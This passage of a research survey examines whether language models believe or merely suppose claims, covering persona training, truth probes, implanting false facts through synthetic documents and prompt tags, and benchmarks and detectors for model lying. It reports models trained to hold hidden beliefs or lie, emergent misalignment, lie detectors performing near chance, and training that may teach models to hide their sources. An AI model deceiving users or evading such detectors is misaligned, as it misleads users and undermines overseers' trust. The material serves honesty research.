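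They induced the personas in several ways. The lightest was a prompt describing the character's period, manner and knowledge. With this prompt, Llama 3.3 70B answered as the character every time when asked things like its name and birthplace. For ordinary persona training, they trained the model on 300 replies in character. A more thorough method, character training, began with a short description of the persona's voice and worldview. They trained the model to prefer replies that fitted this description, then trained it on the character's descriptions of itself.

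For comparison, they included emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more widely. Here the training was on bad medical advice.

The team put each statement in a user's message and read the probe at its end. They then rescaled the readings so that the average known falsehood scored 0 and the average known truth scored 1:

calibrated reading = (reading − average for falsehoods) / (average for truths − average for falsehoods)

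If falsehoods average −2 and truths average 3, a statement with a raw reading of −1 has a calibrated reading of 1/5, or 0.2. Lift is how far training raises the calibrated reading. The researchers also had the model assert each claim and then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depends on the claim. The next section describes where these tests come from. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

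| Training | Lift | Defended when challenged | Used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary persona training | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After ordinary persona training, false claims that the personas would have believed had a calibrated probe reading of 0.43, compared with 0.86 for truths they would have accepted. The models spoke fluently in character, but when challenged, they defended the false beliefs only 14% of the time across the personas, compared with 65% for the truths. Modesty in the characters probably doesn't explain this difference. The instructions for playing Darwin, for example, call for modesty and an admission of uncertainty, but a modest Darwin should have been about as willing to back down over a truth he accepted as over the aether. What the models had learned about the world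 evidently affected which of their characters' opinions they would defend.

The lifts in the table aren't strictly comparable. The figure for emergent misalignment covers only denials of historical atrocities and praise for the people responsible, while the two percentages beside it pool 13 kinds of claim. Some of that praise, such as calling Stalin a great leader, is as much a moral judgement as a factual one. The +0.12 for character training appears elsewhere in the paper as the difference in movement between falsehoods the persona would believe and those it would reject, measured at an earlier layer. At the layer used for emergent misalignment, that difference is +0.20.

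Still, after the same amount of training, a model with emergent misalignment defended 46% of its claims, while a model trained to be Ada Lovelace defended 3%. The researchers suggest that persona training selects a character the model already contains, while emergent misalignment changes the model's worldview. Marks and colleagues would describe both as changes of character. In their account, training on bad medical advice leads the model to infer that the Assistant is the sort of character who gives such advice, perhaps out of malice. The two accounts are compatible if changing the Assistant's character changes the model more deeply than teaching it to play Darwin.

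However, the misaligned models' behaviour didn't closely follow their probe readings. They defended their false claims at high rates even about plain facts, where the lift was only +0.01. They may have become stubborn. Stubbornness alone can't explain this, because Llama defended falsehoods more often than truths (56% against 35%), but the possibility makes the percentages weaker evidence of belief.

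Describing the persona in a prompt had a smaller effect on the probe. Llama's readings fell for every kind of statement. On the probe's original scale, they fell by 1.61 for truths the persona would have accepted and 1.88 for falsehoods it would have rejected, but only 0.91 for falsehoods it would have believed. The aether therefore ended up with a higher reading than other falsehoods, though it moved no closer to "true". The general drop looks a little like the bottom row of the first table, but the extra text in the prompt could also have caused it.

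This advantage also did not depend entirely on the right persona. In one version, the researchers gave Llama no description of a character, only 32 questions with first-person biographical answers. The advantage was 0.88 when the answers came from the persona, 0.67 when they came from other historical people, and 0.33 when the researchers used encyclopaedia facts instead. Much of the advantage seems to come simply from reading about the past.

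A model that had really adopted Darwin's worldview should also be less sure of things Darwin would have rejected. Sturgeon and colleagues tested this with modern truths that contradict each persona's beliefs. Character training lowered the probe readings for these truths more than for other truths, but prompts, biographical answers and ordinary persona training did not. Models given character training also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model.

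Behavioural evidence also suggests that models use their own information when playing characters who lack it. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, wrote 480 scenes in which a character couldn't know something that was in the model's prompt. In one, two mechanics talk in Spanish about a mirror hidden in the warehouse, within earshot of a character who doesn't know the language. A companion then asks about the conversation, and the character's reply mentions a mirror and a warehouse. To rule out lucky guesses, Zhang paired every scene with a version that had a different object and place. Across 11 open-weight models, characters used speech they couldn't understand 67 percentage points more often than guessing would explain, and speech they couldn't hear 72 points more often. Most of the models could correctly say what the character had heard or understood.

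Five of six proprietary models rarely made this mistake, so it isn't inevitable. It also concerns facts in the prompt, whereas Darwin's ignorance concerns facts the model learned in training. But Zhang found that changing only the layout of the scene's data took Gemma-4-31B from never using unheard speech to using it 62 points above the guessing rate. Probe experiments also differ in layout, so a result from one may not hold in another.

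### Why one probe reversed and the other barely moved

The experiments by Sturgeon and colleagues and by Lampinen and colleagues both used a truth probe but differed in almost everything else. The first seems to show that role-play is shallow, and the second that it can reverse a model's representation of the facts.

| | Lampinen and colleagues | Sturgeon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
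| Where they read the probe | At the word "Yes" or "No" | At the end of a full statement |
| Whose turn it was | The model's | The user's |
| What established the role | A conversation about the topic tested | A description, biographical answers or training |
| What they trained the probe on | Answers in a chat, including opposite day | Plain statements outside any chat |

Model size probably doesn't explain the difference. Within the Gemma family, the readings reversed more weakly at 12 billion parameters than at 27 billion and changed little at 4 billion. If the effect also grew with size across model families, Llama should have shown the larger effect.

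Much of the clash could come from where in the conversation the activations were read. At the word "Yes", the model is in the middle of its character's reply, so the activation may reflect whether that reply suits the character. At the end of a user's statement, the character has heard a claim but hasn't answered it. The model might represent a claim quite differently when its character makes it than when its character hears it. Sturgeon and colleagues write that their results don't change significantly when the statement is in the model's own turn, but the appendix they cite for this describes a different check, on retrained probes. Being in the model's turn can't be enough by itself to reverse a reading, because the answers that followed Gemma's stories were in its turn too.

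Gemma's probe readings reversed only for the subject of the conversation, on which its character had already taken a position several times. Nobody had discussed the aether with Darwin before the probe was read. The biographical answers were about his life, and the training questions included which smell takes him back somewhere. His readings on the aether may therefore be more like Gemma's readings on general facts, which held steady, than its readings on chakras. The comparison is imperfect because Darwin would have believed in the aether, whereas a god who talks about chakras has no particular reason to think that sound crosses a vacuum. Still, having already asserted a claim could matter a great deal, and Lampinen and colleagues didn't separate that effect from the effect of playing a character who would assert it.

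Some topics also change the model's character more than others. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a direction in activations that shows how close a model is to its usual assistant persona. They followed three models, one of them Llama 3.3 70B, through conversations of up to 15 exchanges. Help with coding or writing kept the models close to the assistant persona, while emotional conversations and philosophical ones about AI self-awareness moved them well away from it. The consciousness conversation was therefore the kind likely to bring out another character, though Lu and colleagues didn't read truth probes in their conversations.

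A long conversation may help to establish a role, but length alone doesn't seem to explain the reversal. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* documents changes in what models say and in the actions they choose as the context grows. However, opposite day took only three exchanges, the two-sided argument reversed the readings from one speaker to the next, and a single self-critical reply undid part of the change. Lu and colleagues likewise found that the user's latest message predicted a model's distance from the assistant well, but predicted the change from its previous reply poorly. In the Darwin experiments, the average advantage for the persona's false beliefs was 0.88 with either 10 or 32 biographical answers.

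Lampinen and colleagues trained their probe to withstand opposite day, which should have made it the steadier of the two, but that training doesn't guarantee that it will withstand other roles. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested how well probes carry over to new kinds of statements and prompts on Llama 3.3 70B, the main model in the Darwin study. Probes trained on ordinary facts also worked on definitions, logic, ethics and even fiction, where "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" counts as true. But they failed when the prompt was "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". Their AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other, was about 0.55, barely better than chance.

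A probe trained on all these materials together did well on all of them, including the dishonest pretence. This shows how much the training material matters, but not that the combined probe found what Llama believes. Ying and colleagues counted true statements as the lies in the pretence, because the user expected false ones. The combined probe may therefore have learned to reverse its output with the pretence, whereas Lampinen and colleagues trained theirs not to reverse on opposite day. If activations contain directions of both kinds, two probes applied to the same model at the same moment could give opposite results about whether it "really" thinks the aether exists.

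Ying and colleagues also read their probes in the model's own turn, so either the turn or the training could explain their result. Probe training, position, turn and topic all remain plausible explanations, because nobody seems to have changed them one at a time.

A researcher could easily have Llama play Darwin and apply both kinds of probe to the claim that light travels through the aether, once in a user's message and once as Darwin's own "Yes" to a question. She could repeat this after Darwin has defended the aether for several exchanges, and again with an opening line announcing that the conversation is a play. If only Darwin's "Yes" reads as true, the probe is probably detecting what suits the character. If the user's statement also reads as true once Darwin has defended the aether, the role has changed how the model treats the claim, whoever makes it. If Darwin's "Yes" still reads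 as false when the conversation is announced as a play, the probe can distinguish an open pretence from a role that the model has slipped into.

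## Training a false claim into a model

To find out whether a test detects belief, researchers have to try it on a model that believes something false. This is difficult with ordinary models because nobody has a list of the falsehoods they picked up in training. Some researchers therefore train a chosen falsehood into a model. They know which claim they added and how, and can compare the model with the original. They can also put the same claim in the original model's prompt and see whether it behaves differently from the model trained on the claim.

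Training a model on a false claim doesn't guarantee that the model believes it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that the model may only be role-playing, and that checking for an implanted belief takes much the same methods as checking for any other belief.

### Cakes, Kansas and gravity

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims one at a time, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. They sorted the claims into four levels of plausibility.

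| Grade | Number | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the training data ends | 5 | President Trump dropped his April 2025 tariff plan within days | Nothing the model has read |
| Recent event | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from their constitution in August 2022 | News reports in the training data |
| Subtle | 5 | Children dream only in black and white until the age of three or four | Specialist knowledge |
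| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Basic knowledge |

Another egregious claim is that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

For each claim, the researchers wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true. The description can settle some questions that the Ramsey test leaves open. For example, if gravity followed a different law, a year on Earth might or might not be the same length, and the description can specify which. But a model may then give the expected answer because it read it in the description, without working anything out.

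The researchers put each claim into the model in three ways. For prompting, they had another model write 20 system prompts that were as convincing as possible, and used the best one. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights so that the model connects a subject, such as the best temperature for baking cakes, with a new answer. The third method was synthetic document finetuning, which trains the model further on generated documents that treat the claim as true. They generated 40,000 documents for each claim, such as news articles and textbook passages, at a cost of about $80. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages because otherwise the model kept bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations.

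To compare the results, they proposed a measure called belief depth, which has three parts. Generality is how widely the model uses the claim. In one test, they asked the model to estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, since hotter ovens may wear out sooner. Robustness is how well the claim survives challenge. In one test, they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. The third part is whether the model represents the claim internally as it represents things it knows, which they tested with truth probes. Sturgeon and colleagues took the behavioural tests for their Darwin and Ada Lovelace models from this work.

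Direct editing did poorly on nearly everything. The table compares the other two methods, leaving out egregious claims, which were generally harder to implant.

| Test | Claim in the prompt | Claim trained in with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Related tasks | Model usually uses it | Model usually uses it |
| Instruction to scrutinise its beliefs | Model often drops it | Model usually keeps it |
| Four-turn argument with another model | Model often drops it | Model usually keeps it |
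| Standard truth probe | Usually reads as true | Usually reads as true |
| Stricter truth probe | Reads as false | Reads as true only for the most plausible claims |

Tests on related tasks alone would have shown little difference between a model that had read the claim and one that had trained on it, as the theory of supposition predicts.

A model may also mention a claim without letting it affect its answer. One of the subtle claims is that traders unconsciously set prices at ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. The researchers asked models how much tuition revenue universities in the north-eastern United States earn from graduate programmes that combine psychology with finance. The prompted model and the trained model both mentioned the imaginary Fibonacci effect as a reason for demand, but the trained model estimated $66 million and the prompted model $23 million. The directly edited model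 didn't mention the effect and also estimated about $23 million. The prompted model may therefore not have used the effect in its estimate, though these are single answers to a vague question and the difference may be chance.

Models used a false claim more widely when they were trained on varied documents about it. Models trained on 40,000 paraphrases of one description answered direct questions about as well as models trained on varied documents, but they used the claim much less in indirect tasks.

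### Asking the model to think again

Kansas voters actually rejected the abortion amendment, with 59% against. When asked plainly about the vote, both a prompted model and a trained one answered that the amendment had passed. The researchers then repeated the question and told each model to ignore any false claim it had been taught. The prompted model now answered that voters had rejected the amendment, but the trained model still answered that it had passed.

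This test is easier for the prompted model, because the suspicious claim is in its prompt. The trained model is told only that something it believes is false, and has to guess what. Another test removes that advantage by showing each model a passage containing the false claim and asking what is wrong with it. The prompted model picked out the result of the vote. The trained model questioned only whether a ban on abortion after six weeks was still blocked, and then repeated that the amendment had passed. In general, trained models found the falsehood only for the least plausible claims.

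Longer reasoning had a negligible effect. The researchers trained six of the claims into Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and had it write up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning. The model changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases.

The prompted model evidently still had the real answer, since asking it to reconsider was enough to bring that answer back, as one would expect with a supposition. The trained model responded to such requests more like a believer. But trained models gave up the implanted claim much more often when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. For most grades of claim, the original model accepted the false claim after a search that supported it about as often as the trained models accepted the truth, so documents displaced genuine knowledge and implanted claims to a similar degree. Slocum and colleagues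 attribute this to a general sensitivity to whatever the context presents with authority, which leaves open whether either model's beliefs had changed or it was only relying on the source.

They also compared the trained models with a model prompted to pretend that the claim was true. The pretending model did well on ordinary questions and badly when told to scrutinise its answers. It also tended to drop the pretence when a false answer would cause real harm, and then went along with the subtle claims and recent events much less often than the trained models did. Raising the stakes is a good way to tell a believer from a pretender, as Friedman and Duede argued, though it works only if the pretender cares about the harm.

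Claims that contradict basic knowledge were brittle. The model trained on the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance used that rule to solve physics problems, yet called it false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. When shown the true and false descriptions side by side, models seldom chose the false one for egregious claims, whether they had read the claim in a prompt or been trained on it. The probability that the original model gave to the false answer predicted fairly well how deeply training would implant the claim, with an r² of about 0.6 on most tests. The tests don't show whether the gravity model has a fragmented belief or has learned to answer physics questions in a certain way without believing anything new about gravity.

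### What the probes found

Slocum and colleagues first trained a standard truth probe on general knowledge. For most claims, it classified the false statement as true and the real fact as false, whether the model had been given the claim in its prompt or trained on it. The probe therefore couldn't distinguish the two cases. This fits the earlier finding that such probes respond to what the text presents as true. Telling the model to scrutinise its beliefs did separate the two cases, because it lowered the probe's readings more for prompted claims than for trained ones.

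They then built a stricter probe, using the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a single model, and added 20 subjects about which they implanted nothing. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each subject. The probe could learn from examples what implanted falsehoods look like inside the model. Because the true claims were also implanted with synthetic documents, the probe couldn't succeed just by recognising claims that came from such documents.

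This probe detected the prompted claims and most of the trained ones. It missed all the trained claims about events after the training data ends and three of the five about recent events. Those three are better evidence than the after-cutoff claims, because training had to override what the model had already learned. For the after-cutoff events, the model had nothing to unlearn, and it often favored the false version even before training because the researchers had chosen real events that were surprising.

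Even if a probe can pick out an implanted claim, the model may not disbelieve it. To see what the probe relied on, Slocum and colleagues broke its direction down with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into components that people can often interpret. Some components that counted towards "false" responded to conspiracy theories and mistaken geography. Another responded to "what if" questions, such as how much helium it would take to lift an elephant. They suggest that the model may represent implanted claims somewhat like hypotheticals.

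If so, part of the model would represent the claim as a supposition even while its answers sounded like belief. The evidence for this is thin, because the component was only the fourteenth strongest in the probe and it responded to absurd scenarios, so it may track absurdity. Other components responded to how ordinary something is, probably because the documents kept describing the claims as surprising.

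Training also leaves traces unrelated to belief. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined five of these false claims, including the ones about cakes and Kansas, and found signs of the training in the difference between the original and trained models' activations. Slocum and colleagues found such signs even while the models processed unrelated web pages. An implanted claim is therefore at best an imperfect copy of an ordinary belief, since a person who has changed her mind about cakes doesn't think about cakes whenever she reads about something else.

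### Warnings and pretence during training

The documents described so far presented their claims as true. In an appendix, Slocum and colleagues used documents that did not, and the results bear directly on whether a claim that a model only supposes during training remains a supposition afterwards.

The researchers first put a warning at the top of every document, stating that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also identified the false parts. After training, they asked the models the usual questions without the warning. The models were less likely to accept the egregious claims, but the warnings had little or no effect on whether they accepted the more plausible ones. But when asked whether the documents were trustworthy, models easily spotted the warning and recognised that the contents were false.

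In the other experiment, the researchers trained the model on conversations instead of documents. They put the false description in a system prompt, labeled it false, and instructed the model to pretend it was true while talking to the user. The assistant's replies in these conversations treated the description as true. The researchers then removed the system prompt and tested the model with ordinary questions. The model no longer accepted the claims, whatever their grade.

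| What the training text contained | Answers to ordinary questions afterwards |
|---|---|
| Documents with a warning | Fewer egregious claims accepted, the rest much as before |
| Conversations with a warning | Fewer egregious claims accepted, the rest much as before |
| Documents with an instruction to pretend | No egregious claims accepted, the rest weaker on the hardest test |
| Conversations with an instruction to pretend | No false claims accepted |

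The second row rules out the conversational format as the whole explanation. Training on conversations with an instruction to pretend did not change the model's ordinary answers, but training on conversations with a warning usually did. This also weakens the suspicion that synthetic documents merely teach a model to pretend. If they did, we might expect the model to need a cue to pretend, as it did after training with the instruction, but the models trained on documents needed none.

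Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction to pretend directs the changes towards whatever part of the model handles role-play and leaves its usual truthful character unchanged. They didn't look inside the model to check. The system prompt contained the whole false description, so a simpler explanation is that the model could produce the right replies from the prompt and had little left to learn from training.

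A later study, *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026), gives this some support. Its training documents also followed a prompt that stated the false claim, but nothing told the model to pretend. In trial runs, the researchers varied the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. At the lowest of three rates, the model came to accept the claims when the prompt stated them, but without the prompt it accepted them no more often than before training. At the two higher rates, it began to accept them without the prompt too. So if the learning rate is low enough, a model can learn to accept a claim only when the prompt states it, even without being told to pretend.

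The more mundane explanation doesn't account for all the results, because the longer warnings also summarised the false description, and training on documents with those warnings still implanted the plausible claims. A fairer comparison would use the same conversations and the same full description, with and without the instruction to pretend.

What a model learns under an instruction can also come back without that exact instruction. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports on models trained to write insecure code. Such training can produce broader bad behaviour, known as emergent misalignment. When the training prompt described the model as a malicious, evil assistant, the bad behaviour rarely appeared under ordinary prompts afterwards. But the prompt "You are evil" easily brought it back, and prompts that only mentioned writing code, whether secure or insecure, brought it back to some degree.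 Someone who discharges a supposition keeps only the conditional "if A, then C", whereas conditions roughly similar to A could also set off the behaviour in these models. A pretence about cakes might likewise return in a conversation that only resembles the training, such as a story set in a bakery.

The warnings also make it questionable to call the implanted claims beliefs. A belief should respond to evidence, and a label explaining that a document is false is excellent evidence against it. Yet the labels hardly mattered, and neither did the apparent credibility of the sources. Slocum and colleagues got much the same results whether the documents cited real institutions, invented ones or none. The results depended instead on whether the documents stated the claim clearly and agreed with one another. The model can weigh a warning when asked about it in conversation, but it seems not to use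 that ability during training. The same is presumably true of much of what models learn in their original training, so this doesn't distinguish implanted claims from the rest of a model's knowledge.

### A tag for any claim

Synthetic document finetuning requires a new round of training for every claim or set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger wanted a single model that would believe any claim they put in a special tag in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false claims, with each document's claim stated in a tag before it, and then tested the model on claims it had not been trained on.

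A response counted as showing belief only if the model acted on the claim and never named the tag or the prompt as its source, in its answer or written reasoning. The second condition was needed because the original model could act on the claim while attributing it to the prompt, with phrases like "the provided facts state that". In one test, it acted on the claim in 30% of responses but did so without mentioning the source in only 8%. The trained model, given a tag with the claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995, wrote that it remembered this and worked out that the company was 28 years old.

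On simple questions, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original model. It rose to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and to 0.86 after 10,000, a gain of about ten percentage points per tenfold increase in claims. With the larger Qwen3.6-27B, trained on 1,000 or 4,000 claims, the result depended heavily on the criterion. The rate was about 90% if the model only had to act on the claim, but at most 20% if it also had to do so without citing the claim's source.

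The claims held up less well under pressure than ones trained in individually. In one test, the researchers asked about a claim, told the model that reliable sources contradicted it, and then told it that authoritative references stated the opposite. The original model asserted the claim throughout in 0.6% of conversations, mostly because it rejected the claim from the start. The trained model did so in 47%, and models each trained on a single claim did so more often. The method also made models more willing to accept other unreal things, though less so than training on a single claim did. This goes beyond the smallest change in belief needed to accept the trained claims. On average, the original model gave invented names such as "the Ondari River" a 0.8% chance of being real, compared with 11.6% for the model trained with the tag and 34.3% for models trained on one false claim.

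Because a model can learn to talk as if it believes something, Sutradhar and Roger also examined its internal activations. They used a Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an intermediate activation makes more likely in the output, and counted how many of the top ten meant something like "false" or "wrong" in English or Chinese. The table gives the average count over the middle layers, measured just after the model had read the claim in the tag.

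| Model | Claim in the tag | Falsity words among the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Trained with the tag | True | 0.010 |
| Trained with the tag | False | 0.013 |
| Trained on one false claim | That claim | 0.006 |
| Trained on one false claim | A different false claim | 0.324 |

The original model registered false claims as false, and the model trained with the tag hardly did. This is better evidence than the belief rate, because the researchers never trained the model to produce a low readout, but it is still hard to interpret. For a separate set of false statements, training cut the readout from 1.74 to about 0.3 when the statement was in the prompt without the tag, and to almost nothing when it was inside the tag. The model may have learned to believe what the tag contains, or to treat it as true only while the tag is there, which would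 be closer to supposing. The researchers didn't measure the original model's readout after an explicit "suppose". If that instruction also removed the falsity words, the readout couldn't be used to distinguish belief from supposition.

The readout also did not predict which claims the trained model would maintain under push-back; the correlation across its claims was 0.03.

### Silence about the source

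The criterion is sensible in that, on Swanson's account, someone who supposes a claim knows that she is supposing it and can usually say so. A model that writes "the provided facts state that" shows something like this awareness. But people also cite sources for things they believe. Someone who read in this morning's newspaper that an actor has retired may well begin with "according to the paper". Sutradhar and Roger found that a model did the same with claims about events after its training data ends. It had no earlier knowledge of the events, so it attributed the claims to the prompt, and its belief rate fell below that of models trained on the single claim. When they rewrote claims as news articles or policy documents, the rate for Qwen3-8B fell from 0.77 to about 0.4 because it cited the documents more. The criterion may here count an ordinary, well-sourced belief as a failure to believe.

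A model's silence about its source is no more reliable a sign of belief, since the mathematician doesn't repeat "supposing that √2 is a fraction" on every line of her proof. The training documents stated each claim flatly, and the researchers had filtered out any that mentioned the tag, so a model that imitates them will stop citing its source whether or not its attitude to the claim has changed. It can also be hard to judge whether a response cites its source. In one response that passed the test, the model had reasoned that Mark Zuckerberg created the programming language Python in 2015, "as per the given account". The judge may have accepted this because the question had used the phrase "based on this account".

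Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for some responses over others, and rewarded the model only when it acted on the claim without mentioning the tag or the prompt. The belief rate rose to match that of individually trained models on some tests. The share of conversations in which the model maintained the claim when challenged also rose, from 47% to 55%, so the training may have changed slightly more than whether the model mentions the tag or the prompt. But the model did slightly worse than before on questions that took the truth for granted. Sutradhar and Roger warn that the model may have learned to stop mentioning the tag without believing the claim any more than before, and that training against a measure of belief makes the measure harder to trust.

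Failed attempts support this. An early reward function gave some credit for indirect references to the prompt. The model then acted on 95% of the claims, but when asked directly, it cited the prompt in 78% to 93% of those cases. In another run, with a higher learning rate, the model reached a belief rate of 1.0, but it had almost stopped reasoning in writing and so had little opportunity to mention its source.

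## What this means for testing whether a model is honest

Evaluations of honesty commonly define lying as stating something you believe to be false, a definition that goes back to the philosopher Don Fallis. To apply it, a tester has to know what the model believes and whether it has really stated anything.

Suppose a tester asks a model for Australia's capital, gets "Canberra", and then searches its other conversations for contradictions. In one, a user wrote "Suppose Sydney is the capital of Australia. Where does parliament sit?" and the model replied "In Sydney". A program that compares the two answers will count this as a lie, although the user only asked what would follow. In another, a sightseeing company has told the model to play Bruce, a local guide who calls Sydney the capital. A tourist who needs to visit her embassy asks Bruce if that's true, and he says yes. She can't see the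 company's instructions and doesn't know the model is playing a part, so she may well go to the wrong city. A tester who has learned from the first mistake may wrongly excuse this answer as role-play.

In both conversations, somebody asked the model to treat a false claim as true, and the model's attitude to the claim could be the same. The difference is that the user knew about the request and the tourist didn't.

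### How evaluations establish a belief

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Richard Ren and colleagues ask a model a neutral question about each claim three times to establish what it believes. For yes-or-no claims, they check the answer with two indirect questions. A pressure prompt then gives the model a reason to say something false, for instance in a press statement. Another model identifies which answer each reply commits to, and a program compares the answers. Ren and colleagues add to Fallis's definition the condition that the speaker intends the listener to accept the false statement. They tried to build this intent into the scenarios but don't test for it.

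In a test of 30 models in early 2025, none was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. Among the ten models listed, the share of lies ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

MASK's designers partly anticipated both of the tester's mistakes. They left out obvious games, such as "Say that the Moon is made of cheese", and prompts that offer "new evidence", which might change what the model believes. But one of the six categories has no neutral questions. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) says that in that category, the system prompt gives the model private facts and encourages it to tell the user something else. MASK counts these facts as the model's beliefs because the prompt supplied them, but the model never learned them in training and may only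 be supposing them.

Liars' Bench, by Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues, covers both prompted and trained lies. In one of its tests, an answer counts as a lie if the model answers a science question correctly under several harmless phrasings but wrongly when the question sounds dangerous. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, had another model check these labels for Llama 3.3 70B. The second model's judgments differed from 13% of the labels on honest answers and 34% of the labels on lies. Part of the problem is that roughly a third of the source questions may have a wrong or ambiguous official answer. Liars' Bench reported that lie detectors did little better than chance in many of its settings, but the doubtful labels make it hard to know how much of that was due to the detectors.

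Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute define lying more strictly than Liars' Bench does. They require the model to know, in the same conversation, that its statement is false. By their account, Liars' Bench also accepts a contrary belief that appears only in some other context. They examined seven families of models that researchers had trained to lie or hide something, and found limited evidence that these models believed the opposite of what they said. A model trained to call the sky green, for example, may have come to believe that the sky is green, or may say "green" as a reflex.

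So the researchers trained 13 models of their own, covering seven hidden behaviours. One of these models takes every user to be a woman. If the user asks it to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender, it reasons that the user is female and writes "allée". If the user asks whether it knows her gender, it reasons that it does, then says it doesn't. The researchers kept only training examples in which the written reasoning showed the belief. They then tested the gender models on new tasks where gender mattered but nobody asked about it. Models built on Qwen 3.5 27B used the trained gender in 60% of cases, and those built on Qwen 3.6 27B did so in 78%. An older model that other researchers had trained to take users for women assumed they were men 23% of the time.

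To train in this belief, Cooney and colleagues generated examples by giving the original model a system prompt telling it that it knew the user to be female (or male, for the models with the opposite belief), then removed the prompt before training. The original model may only have been going along with the prompt. The trained model uses the claim without the instruction, which suggests it isn't merely supposing it, though a persona that treats everyone as a woman would do the same. It would help to see how the trained model responds when a user mentions being a father.

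The table shows how three detectors did on ordinary prompted lies and on these trained models. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so 0.5 is chance.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on prompts that ask for honesty or deception | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe read while the model answers "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
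| Classifier that uses answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A judge model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained models, but it had an advantage because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed the belief. Cooney and colleagues see a circular problem here, since proving that a model is lying requires first detecting its real belief, so every proven lie is one that some method can already detect.

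Their prompted lies include role-play, and they warn that a model playing a character might temporarily and sincerely adopt the character's belief. They therefore use the prompted set mainly to compare detectors. They tested four detectors on that set across 31 models of very different sizes, and all four worked better on more capable models.

### Prompts that models may not take seriously

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, by Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind, argues that researchers don't yet have the clearly labelled examples they would need to test a detector. The paper focuses on strategic deception, in which a system tries to give somebody a false belief in order to achieve something. A poker player who bluffs does this, because she is thinking about what her opponent will conclude. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may just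 have learned that whining works. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda suspect that a good deal of apparent lying by models is closer to the dog's learned behaviour than to strategic deception.

In other cases, the model may be writing fiction. In a MASK example from the category without neutral questions, the model plays a secret service agent who knows of a security breach and has to answer the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that everything was secure, but it also described its own ramrod posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. MASK would count this as a lie. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see system prompts like MASK's in real use. The larger and newer models mostly found them much less plausible than prompts from real developers. Asked who had probably written a MASK prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro often named an AI safety researcher. These results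 don't show that a model has such doubts before anyone asks.

A prompt can also change the belief that a tester is relying on. Smith and colleagues told Gemini "You are Qwen", the name of a rival company's model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. They succeeded with convincing evidence that it couldn't be Qwen, and with prompts that were close to jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's training. Gemini dropped the claim more easily when it had been told "Pretend you are Qwen". This is one of the few direct comparisons between asserting a claim to a model and asking it to pretend, and the results are roughly what the evidence test predicts for belief and supposition. A tester who had established beforehand that the model called itself Gemini would have counted "I'm Qwen" as a lie, though after the plain assertion it was probably sincere. However,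 a model's beliefs about its own identity may be unusually easy to override, since it has little evidence about its identity beyond its training and its prompt.

Testing for falsehood instead of deception, as Fallis's definition allows, doesn't remove the problem. If a model knows it is only playing a guard, its statement "I am on duty tonight" is false even when it is true in the story.

### True answers from a conspiracy theorist

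In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) avoid some of this by specifying whose belief counts. They define a model's default belief as the answer that its usual assistant gives consistently when it has no incentive to lie. They sampled five answers to each question from the assistant and discarded questions that it got wrong. By their definition, a model lies whenever it contradicts its default belief, even if the statement suits the character it is playing.

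The prompts described 15 characters whose views conflict with the facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. The prompts did not dictate any answers. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered 1,486 questions twice, once in character and once as the assistant, for a total of 8,916 responses. The first author checked that every answer in character fitted the character's beliefs and that every answer as the assistant was correct.

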